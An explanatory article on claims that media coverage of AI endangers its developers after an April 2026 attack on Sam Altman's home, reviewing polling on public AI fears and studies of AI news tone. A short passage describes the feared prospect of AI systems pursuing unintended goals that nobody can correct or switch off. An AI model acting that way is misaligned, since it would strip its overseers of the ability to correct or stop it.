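# Media coverage, public fear of AI and the effects on AI developers

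## The claim that stories about AI put its developers in danger

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 10 April 2026 he published a blog post about an attack on his home that morning and suggested in it that journalism had put him in danger. Other people in the industry and in government made similar claims over the following days. These claims share the idea that stories about artificial intelligence (AI) frighten the public, and that some frightened people become a threat to those who build it.

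FBI agent Villalobos (2026) wrote in *Criminal Complaint* that the attacker threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to a driveway gate and injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

Altman began his post with a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped would dissuade "the next person". "There was an incendiary article about me a few days ago," he then wrote, in a passage that TheWrap reprinted in *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He did not name the article, a long profile in *The New Yorker* about whether the public could trust him. Someone had told him the day before that the article was coming at a time of "great anxiety about AI" and made things more dangerous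 for him, and he had brushed this aside. Now he was awake in the middle of the night, angry, and thinking that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

Altman also conceded that fear and anxiety about AI are "justified", because society is going through its largest change in a long time, "and perhaps ever". He asked for a "society-wide response", including policies for what he expects to be a "difficult economic transition", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. If the fear is justified, a journalist does nothing wrong merely by adding to it, so Altman's complaint has to be about where people direct their fear and what they then do.

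Altman soon took back part of what he had said. An editor at Transformer, an AI newsletter, pointed out that Altman had implied that a critical article was responsible for the attack. Altman then said on X that he regretted some of his wording, Wong reported in the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*. According to The Decoder, the word was "incendiary", which Altman called a "bad word choice" after a "tough day". Neither outlet reported that he withdrew his broader point about words and narratives.

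Others voiced similar concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quoted San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI, and a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who blamed "doomers", a disparaging name for people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying of some of the ideas in circulation that "they do have consequences". Altman, however, had in mind an article about his own honesty, while Krishnan had in mind warnings that AI will kill everyone, which come from different people and may have different effects.

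People in this dispute tend to confuse four questions: whether a story is true, whether it frightens people, whether it moves anyone to act, and whether its author is to blame if someone does. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, a profile can be accurate and frightening without moving anyone to act. In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, the journalist Wright (2026) separates the last two questions. He thinks writers bear no moral responsibility for violence that they neither espoused nor meant to encourage, but that it is still legitimate to ask whether certain kinds of speech make violence more likely.

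### The companies and the harms people fear

An AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI models, or a person who works for one. Besides OpenAI, the companies that come up most in this debate are Anthropic, which makes the model Claude and is led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; Elon Musk's xAI; and Microsoft, whose AI division Mustafa Suleyman runs. A few well-known men therefore represent the whole technology in public, which makes it easy for someone angry about AI to direct that anger at a particular person.

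Fears about AI range from job loss to human extinction. Job loss is the most ordinary. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Suleyman predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within a year to 18 months. Another fear is that people will use AI to do harm. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it could find security holes in widely used software, and shared it with large technology companies so that they could patch the holes first. People also fear losing control of AI itself, because a developer might build a system that pursues goals nobody intended and that nobody can correct or switch off. If such a system were far more capable than people, it could cause human extinction. Researchers use the term existential risk for the risk of extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe.

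Wong also lists mental health and war among critics' worries. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots contributed to the deaths of relatives.

The kind of fear a story feeds matters. Most Americans are pessimistic about AI, but generally because of more immediate concerns such as automation at work and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The document that police found on Moreno-Gama had a section titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". A poll showing that more people fear for their jobs would therefore be of little use in explaining what motivated the document's author.

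### Stories, and what they do to readers

A narrative links events into a story with causes, actors and a lesson, whoever tells it. Examples include the New Yorker profile, a viral post about a machine that escapes its makers, and a chief executive's forecast of mass unemployment. Altman wrote of "narratives" as something that happens to AI developers, but developers also tell many themselves. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* centred its reply to him on this point. Altman later lamented having made AI seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

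A frame is the aspect of a subject that a text makes prominent, such as risk, progress or blame. From the same facts about OpenAI, one writer can produce an article about whether its chief executive is honest, and another an article about what the law should require of the company. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) objected to the first kind, arguing that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. Altman, by contrast, worried that the profile's attention to his character exposed him. They could both be right, because a focus on character may take political pressure off a company while raising the personal risk to its chief executive.

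Critical journalism is reporting that tests the conduct or claims of powerful people against evidence. An insulting post with no reporting behind it does not count. The New Yorker profile is an example of critical journalism, since its reporters spent years on it and spoke to more than 100 people. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the profile mostly fair, though he thought some of the framing was more of a "gotcha" than he would like.

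When people talk about readers' fear of AI, they can mean any of four things, and most confusion about the subject comes from mixing them up. Concern is a stated judgement that something is worrying, which is what most polls measure. Anxiety is a feeling of unease about an uncertain threat. Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person believes a harm to be. Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues.

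A newspaper could truthfully count someone among the public worried about AI even if he were no danger to anybody. Suppose a pollster asks a man whether AI worries him, and he says yes, it's risky. That is concern. Pressed for a number, he puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in ten and says it would be terrible. That is his risk perception, and it is fairly alarming. He then doesn't think about AI again until another pollster calls a year later. He has no anxiety about AI, because he feels nothing about it from one month to the next. He votes based on rents and petrol prices, so the salience of AI is close to zero for him.

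Real surveys can also be mistaken for measures of how worried people are. Angelo cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, and attributed the backlash partly to the industry's own talk about jobs. The poll measured attitudes and doesn't show how many of the 46% are seriously worried. Platformer cited a survey in which AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue. That is evidence of how much voters care about AI, although the fastest-rising issue can still rank well below others.

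### From an article to an attack

The claim behind Altman's post depends on five steps, though he did not lay them out himself: a publication runs a story, readers believe it, the belief makes them anxious, the anxiety turns into hostility towards named people, and someone acts on that hostility. Any of these steps can happen without leading to the next, and they require different kinds of evidence.

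1. *A publication runs a story.* The date and the size of the audience are easy to establish. A claim about one attacker needs more, namely proof that he came across the story, whether by reading it or by reading posts about it. Browsing records, messages or his own writing could supply that. Villalobos mentions no article in the affidavit, though an agent writes such a document only to justify an arrest and can leave out a great deal.

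2. *Readers believe it.* It is no use comparing people who read the profile with people who did not, because those who already distrust Altman are more likely to sit through 18,000 words on whether he deserves trust. Researchers get round this with a survey experiment, a study that shows randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers. Chance decides who reads what, so a difference between large groups probably comes from the text. Belief is also no sign that anything has gone wrong. If the story is true, the readers who believe it are simply better informed.

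3. *Belief becomes anxiety.* Here researchers have to ask about feelings and habits: how often people think about AI, whether the thought makes them tense, whether it keeps them awake. They also have to ask again some weeks later, since unease that someone reports a minute after reading may be gone by the evening. Another poll of concern, however large, does not reach this link.

4. *Anxiety becomes hostility towards named people.* Anxious people do many other things. They retrain, write to their senator, join a march, or stop reading the news. The evidence has to show that anxiety leads people to blame particular executives, and ideally that a story framed around a person produces more of this than a story framed around a law.

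5. *Someone acts.* For a single case, investigators need the suspect's plans and their timing. For a general claim, researchers would have to show that attacks become more frequent with exposure to such stories, over and above whatever else is driving political violence.

It is hard to judge how much of the hostility towards AI developers comes from fear of AI. After the attack, people on Instagram and TikTok posted comments such as "He's not scared enough", which Angelo took as a sign of widespread fear of the technology. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, condemned the attack in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He described the Instagram commenters as ordinary members of the public with no interest in existential risk, and compared their reaction to the one that followed the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. If he is right, some of the hostility towards Altman is hostility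 towards rich executives and was not caused by anxiety about AI. Either way, comment sections are a poor sample of public opinion because commenters are self-selected.

Mowshowitz observed that the vast majority of even deeply angry people never turn violent, and that the recent rise in violence against public figures extends well beyond AI and so needs an explanation unrelated to AI. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Washington Post, in a report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence in support of their beliefs. AI stories published now therefore reach a public that is already becoming more tolerant of such violence.

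Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people read an article and half of them believe it. One believer in ten becomes anxious, one anxious reader in a hundred comes to hate a named executive, and one in ten thousand of those attacks him. That makes 500,000 believers, 50,000 anxious readers, 500 hostile ones and 0.05 attacks, or one attack for every twenty such articles. On these figures almost every anxious reader is harmless, but a sensible executive would still hire guards. A survey experiment could not detect this danger, because the expected number of attackers among 3,000 participants would be 0.00015. Experiments can therefore test the links from reading to anxiety and, with some ingenuity, to hostility, but evidence for the final link has to come from individual cases and counts of rare events.

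The arithmetic also treats the attacker as a typical reader whom the article led through every stage, but he may not have been. A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had carried posts about AI and human extinction for months before the attack, although investigators had not confirmed in April that it was his. Someone who wrote those posts would already have been anxious when the article appeared. The warning that Altman brushed aside fits this case better than it fits the full chain, since his acquaintance spoke of an article arriving *at a time of* great anxiety. On that reading, the journalists gave people who were already afraid a person to be angry with, rather than creating the fear. Altman's wording can be read either way. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) emphasized the public mood in its headline, while The Decoder took him to be tying the attack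 to the profile.

The narrower claim needs less evidence, but it depends heavily on timing. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the profile appeared at the start of the week of the attack, which began on Monday 6 April. Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel that Monday, according to police records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle and summarised in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). No court had tested those records by July, when a judge was still setting the date of a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If the records are accurate, the profile can hardly explain why he travelled from Texas. It could still have hardened or hastened a plan he had already made, but investigators would need something he read, wrote or said between 6 and 10 April to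 show that.

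## What the public thinks about AI risk

Most American adults tell pollsters that AI worries them, and they did so well before anyone attacked Altman's home. Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021. In the 2026 survey, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited, half the share in 2021.

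Almost all of that rise happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned went from 38% to 52% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since. By this measure, Americans were no more concerned in the summer after the attack than they had been three years earlier.

Since 2023, though, two age groups have moved in opposite directions and roughly cancelled each other out. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% now. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Americans have also become more pessimistic about work, with 71% now expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 61% to 73%.

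Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. In their surveys, 40% said more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Gallup describes this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes, though the 2026 figure is close to the 2023 one. Quinnipiac University found a sharper change over a shorter period. In its March 2026 poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from the previous April (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, 2026).

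*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, one conducted shortly before the attack on Altman's home and the other a couple of months after it. In February and March, 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39% in June and July. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about two. *The New Yorker*'s profile of Altman, the attack and Altman's blog post all came between the two surveys. These events probably didn't make the public as a whole much more pessimistic about AI, whatever their effect on individuals. The surveys were able to detect changes in opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over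 the same months.

### Why the polls give different figures

In June 2026, 61% of 1,690 adults polled by the company Verasight agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI" (*AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited*, 2026). In October, 57% told a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that AI is bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A journalist could therefore write in 2026 that about four in ten Americans took a negative view of AI, or about six in ten, depending on the poll.

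| Poll, all 2026 | Subject of the question | Chose a middle answer | Chose the negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Harm and good done by AI | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 35% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Concern and excitement about AI in daily life | 37% | 52% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October | Good or bad for society | not offered | 57% |
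| Verasight, June | Feeling anxious about the rise of AI | not offered | 61% |

Much of the spread between polls comes from whether they offer a middle answer. Just over half of Gallup's respondents said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% said it does more good. ABC and its partners asked people to choose between good and bad, and 42% chose good. Their positive share was 33 points higher than Gallup's, and their negative share was 18 points higher. The comparison is rough because the polls also differ in date and wording, but it suggests that people in the middle are not secretly frightened and, if anything, lean more towards approval than disapproval when they have to pick a side.

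The Pew Research Center's question weighs one feeling against another, so someone who is mildly concerned and not excited at all counts as more concerned than excited. This probably explains why two surveys taken at about the same time seem to disagree about people aged 65 and over. In Pew's June survey, 59% of them were more concerned than excited, the highest share of any age group, and 4% were more excited than concerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found them the least pessimistic age group, with 30% expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country. Older people may lack enthusiasm for AI without being afraid of it.

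Verasight's question comes closest of these to measuring felt unease, but 61% is probably too high an estimate of how many people live with it. Respondents tend to agree with the statements in a survey. About two-thirds of those who agreed with this one did so only "somewhat", and 21% of all adults agreed strongly. In the same survey, 48% agreed that they were excited about what AI could bring to their lives, so at least 8% must have said they were both anxious and excited. The question also doesn't distinguish people who lose sleep over AI from people who felt briefly uneasy when they read the word "anxious".

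The choice of sample seems to matter less than the wording of the question. Pew Research Center, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos (2026), which interviewed 2,545 adults for the October poll, all use panels recruited by random sampling. Verasight combines random recruitment with targeted online recruitment. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 56% were more concerned than excited. That is four points above Pew's figure for all adults in the same month, and the gap could be chance. Quinnipiac's March survey, by contrast, got very different figures from a single sample. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reported that 80% were at least somewhat worried about AI, while 55% thought it would do them more harm than good.

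### Which harms people expect

Job loss is the most consistent fear, but it rarely ranks first when pollsters offer a list. In the October poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH. Job losses came next at 65%, followed by people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), rising economic inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%). In an earlier poll, from August 2025, 77% of respondents worried about AI stirring up political chaos and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

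The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life across its two surveys. People most often expected a bad effect on personal privacy and data security (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%), and the accuracy of news and information online (51%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. The 13 areas did not include extinction or loss of control over AI, so these results don't show how many people fear either.

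People are much more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general than to fear losing their own. In Gallup's survey with Bentley, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers in September 2026 feared technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In response to a broader question about losing a job or having hours cut, 41% of employed people said they were worried, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). People can expect mass unemployment without expecting to lose their own job, so such predictions measure risk perception far better than they measure anxiety.

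Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary even more with the wording. In September 2026, David Shor, a data analyst who advises Democrats, reported that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival" (quoted by thezvi). The October figure for a high risk of extinction was 33%. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between late May and early June said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

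Shor's question is by far the easiest to say yes to. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably answer that AI is very likely to *pose a threat*, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is a threat, but would presumably not say that extinction itself is likely. The September events that alarmed the public can't explain the difference, since the October poll came after them and its figure was still only about half of Shor's. So the 64% shows that most voters take the possibility of extinction seriously, while between a quarter and a third of Americans appear to believe it is likely.

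Even a third of American adults is more than 80 million people. The document police found on Moreno-Gama also discussed extinction, but a belief that so many people share is nearly useless for predicting who will attack someone.

### Concern and salience

Many people who think AI might kill everyone don't treat it as an important political issue. In Jain's poll for The Argument, a magazine, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. By subtraction, only about 2% thought extinction likely and included AI, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left it out.

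In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), Shor's firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, using online panels with 8,559 respondents. By September, AI had risen to 22nd, roughly level with crime. Shor said its salience had increased as much in the past week as in the whole previous year, shortly after a resignation post about AI went viral. thezvi, who expects serious political consequences if AI becomes a leading issue, judged that its salience "for now remains low".

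Later polls broadly support that judgement. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections. That put it 11th of 16 issues, far below the economy at 84% and a little below violent crime at 52%. The 44% is not directly comparable with Jain's 6%, because voters in the Pew survey could call any number of issues very important, while Jain's respondents could pick only two. Many voters care about AI, but few rank it among their top concerns.

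In Jain's view, voters who expect extinction but rank AI low as an issue don't seem very concerned. But some may say "likely" to a pollster without having thought about it before, and others may believe it but see nothing that a politician or anyone else could do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was the potential loss of jobs, including his own, and also mentioned the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Someone like Theusch might well rank AI low as an issue and still be anxious about it.

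A ranking of issues can also understate AI's influence, because AI affects other issues on the list. A voter who fears that a chatbot will take her job may tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in the 2026 elections, adding to worries about the economy without dominating the campaign, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Data centres are another example. They were a major factor for over half of voters in November, though not the most crucial one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But opposition to a building that uses a lot of electricity and water may have little to do with fear of AI. After the elections, Shor spoke of "the birth of a new political issue" at a Democratic conference,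 as Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported, but the audience there had an interest in that being true.

### Who is more worried

Young adults have become the most negative age group on several measures, despite using AI a great deal. In the October poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 say it does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The evidence on jobs is less consistent. Quinnipiac found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities. Two months later, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Pew's June figures fall between the two,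 with adults under 30 as pessimistic as those aged 30 to 64.

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' worry about AI depends on the question, and possibly on the date. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by GZERO Media, nearly equal shares of Democrats (51%) and Republicans (50%) were more concerned than excited about AI. In October 2026, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI is developing too fast. Pew found a similar gap in the importance people gave to AI, which was very important to 54% of those backing Democratic candidates and 34% of those backing Republicans.

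By then, President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and opposed slowing it down, so party loyalty may have begun to shape people's answers, but the evidence for that is thin. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, in which most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and views did not closely follow age or party. The polls with wide party gaps covered different topics, and no two of them used the same question before and after Trump's remarks.

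Education and income appear to divide people less. In May, majorities at every level of education told CBS they doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and in October, majorities in every income group saw a high risk of job losses. Each result comes from a single question, so they don't rule out larger differences on extinction or anxiety.

People who use AI often are less pessimistic about it overall, but they expect some of the same harms. In the June–July survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 29% of heavy users were positive about AI's effect on the country and 29% were negative. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% were positive and 54% negative. Yet similar shares of heavy users and non-users expected AI to harm jobs (57% and 58%) and privacy (69% and 68%). The two groups differed far more on possible benefits. In the earlier survey,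 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users.

Americans are unusually concerned about AI by international standards. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. South Koreans live with a lot of advanced technology, so exposure to it alone does not make a public fearful.

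Polls also measure how people see AI developers. This matters more for the safety of someone like Altman than general pessimism does, because distrust of the industry, though different from hostility toward a particular executive, is closer to it than a fear of losing one's privacy. In a May CBS News poll, large majorities said AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said the companies also want to advance science and medicine. According to Gallup, only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

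### What repeated polls can't show about causes

Public concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but a poll that asks the same question once a year can't show whether people's views changed because they used AI or because of what they learned from the news. People who first tried ChatGPT in those months were also reading about it and hearing experts warn about it.

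The same difficulty applies to September 2026, over a shorter period. The viral resignation post followed a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face, over which a legal group is now suing OpenAI. Shor's weekly figures make it plausible that something in the news increased the salience of AI, because slow economic changes don't usually show up in a single week. But we can't tell from them how much of the increase the post would have produced on its own.

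Comparisons between groups also don't settle whether hearing more about AI makes people more afraid of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 89% of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, more than any other age group, and they were the most pessimistic age group. But 91% of heavy users had heard that much too, compared with 53% of non-users, and heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users. Trying AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may be more likely to use it. Yet Quinnipiac found that use and pessimism rose together nationally. The share of people using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that expectations of personal harm rose by 11 points.

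Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, four months apart, so it could check that its results did not come from a change in who answered. Their answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. So a fair number of people gave noticeably different answers the second time, even though the average barely moved. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others may never have had a firm opinion. Annenberg asked how much they had heard about AI but not what they had heard or from whom, so its data don't show whether someone had read about extinction or read a review of a new chatbot.

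## How news organisations cover AI

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that 33.1% of the articles on AI in four large North American newspapers between January 2022 and September 2024 portrayed it negatively. The share was between 12.8% and 14.7% in English-language news from China, India and the Middle East. Most of the North American articles were still neutral or favourable.

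The two researchers collected 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 news organisations. Many only mentioned AI in passing, and some had nothing to do with it, such as reports about Air India. So they had OpenAI's model GPT-4o list each article's three central topics, and kept the article if AI was one of them. That left 8,924 articles about AI. For comparison, they added a sample of 1,000 discarded articles from each region, bringing the total to 12,924.

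Piper and Pearman mainly studied the lesson each article taught, which they call its story moral. They asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral in one sentence, then reduce it to a few keywords. A model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, so they wrote eight versions and chose one at random for each article. Human annotators rated the keywords for 100 articles without knowing which model had produced them. They found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. This test is fairly easy to pass because many different words can suit the same article. The two models' lists of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly.

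In the North American articles, words such as *skepticism*, *risk*, *exploitation* and *greed* came up unusually often, and *progress*, *prosperity* and *cooperation* unusually rarely. Piper and Pearman counted an article as cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list of 13, which includes *risk* and *safety* but also *trust*, *fairness* and *transparency*. An article about a hospital that won its patients' trust by explaining its software could therefore count as cautionary, though it probably wouldn't frighten readers. The study measures how often newspapers urge care with AI, which is much milder than alarm.

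### Is the press hard on AI in particular?

Piper and Pearman conclude that the cautious tone of North American AI coverage largely reflects a general habit of negativity in the region's press. Among the comparison articles, 40.8% of the North American ones were negative, a higher share than among the articles about AI. In the other regions, between 14.9% and 24.5% of the comparison articles were negative.

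Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI than in those from elsewhere. When researchers compared articles with the same sentiment, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper was responsible for it. The remaining gap was with China and India, since Middle Eastern articles were about as cautionary as North American ones with the same sentiment.

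This argument has two problems. The first is that the prompts printed in the paper are about how a story represents *AI*, not the tone of the whole story. If the models were given the same question for the comparison articles, the 40.8% partly measures how articles that mention AI in passing portray it. The question has no sensible answer for a story about Air India, and a model may have rated the story's overall tone instead. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how negative North American news is overall.

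The other problem is that sentiment and caution overlap. Suppose one newspaper prints ten warnings about AI and another prints two, and the models rate every warning as negative. Both papers' negative articles would be equally cautionary, so the adjusted gap would be zero, even though the first printed five times as many warnings. This overlap probably explains some of the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that an observational analysis can't establish causation. The regional difference in tone is large and hard to dismiss, but the claim that it has little to do with AI, though plausible, is much less certain.

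The choice of news organisations may also explain part of the gap. The Chinese Communist Party controls *China Daily*, and Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera. Both governments want their countries to succeed in AI, which gives the news organisations that depend on them a reason to cover it favourably. Government ties can't explain the whole gap, because privately owned Indian papers were about as positive.

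Piper and Pearman report that an earlier comparison of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) also found North American news relatively negative about AI. That study used older techniques for sorting texts by topic and vocabulary, so the regional difference is unlikely to result from how GPT-4o analyses newspaper articles.

### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Press coverage of AI used to be friendlier. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of articles about AI in six British outlets dealt with the industry's own products, initiatives or announcements. Piper and Pearman reviewed other research from before the chatbots and similarly found that newspapers wrote far more about productivity and efficiency than about ethics or regulation, and often treated the ethical questions they did raise as practical matters.

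Research published after ChatGPT's release describes increasingly negative coverage. One likely reason is that journalists had more people to interview. When a technology has been announced but few people have used it, the company is the obvious source. By 2024, reporters could also interview users, regulators, artists who were suing AI companies, and people who had resigned from them.

Worry about AI appeared in the news before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for its use in healthcare. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which cites their analysis, draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and on interviews with 57 AI professionals. It identifies three recurring debates: how developers create AI, whether AI is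 a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Rating coverage as positive or negative misses much of this. For example, an admiring article about a chatbot that behaves like a colleague could unsettle a reader more than a critical article about faulty software.

Tone also depends heavily on the subject. Among the North American articles Piper and Pearman studied, stories about politics were the most negative about AI, and those about law, media and entertainment were also negative. Stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive.

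In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. This material was also generally positive about medical uses, and became more so over the period. The risks it mentioned were mostly about the quality of information, and it rarely explained that a language model generates its answers instead of looking them up. Professional outlets were more likely to mention risks than TikTok and Reddit were, but they still told readers little about what could go wrong.

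Public opinion follows a similar pattern. Medical research was also the one area where the Annenberg Public Policy Center found more hope than pessimism. This similarity doesn't show whether coverage shaped opinion, because journalists and readers could both be responding to the same facts about medicine.

Most news about AI risk also concerns risks other than extinction. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that coverage of AI risk around the world concentrated on societal, legal and rights-related risks. A count of negative articles therefore combines stories about biased hiring software or copyright with stories about machines that escape human control. The stories about loss of control are much more closely related to the beliefs in the document police found on Moreno-Gama.

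All of these datasets end by December 2024, so they do not cover Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, the attack on Altman's home or the viral resignation post of September 2026. Piper and Pearman expect the regional pattern to be fairly stable because it seems to come from long-standing habits of the press. That is reasonable for the difference between regions, but it gives little reason to think the North American share is still 33%.

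### Why news leans negative

Journalists choose stories by what researchers call news values, such as conflict, surprise, harm and the involvement of powerful people. They will report that a chatbot invented a court case, particularly if a lawyer cited the case to a judge, but not that a chatbot answered a million tax questions correctly. Even if every article is accurate, readers can overestimate how often chatbots invent court cases.

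Competition for readers adds to this. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) used records from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. Across about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. The random assignment means that the wording caused the difference.

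The effect is small for any one headline. Adding one negative word to a headline that would have received 1,000 clicks brings in about 23 more. An editor who tests headlines every day could still learn to prefer gloomier ones without deciding to. In these experiments, words expressing sadness increased clicks, while words expressing fear slightly reduced them. The results therefore help to explain why news is negative, but they are weak evidence that news organisations gain from frightening people. Upworthy also specialised in shareable, often uplifting stories, and its visitors in the early 2010s may have behaved differently from newspaper subscribers reading about AI.

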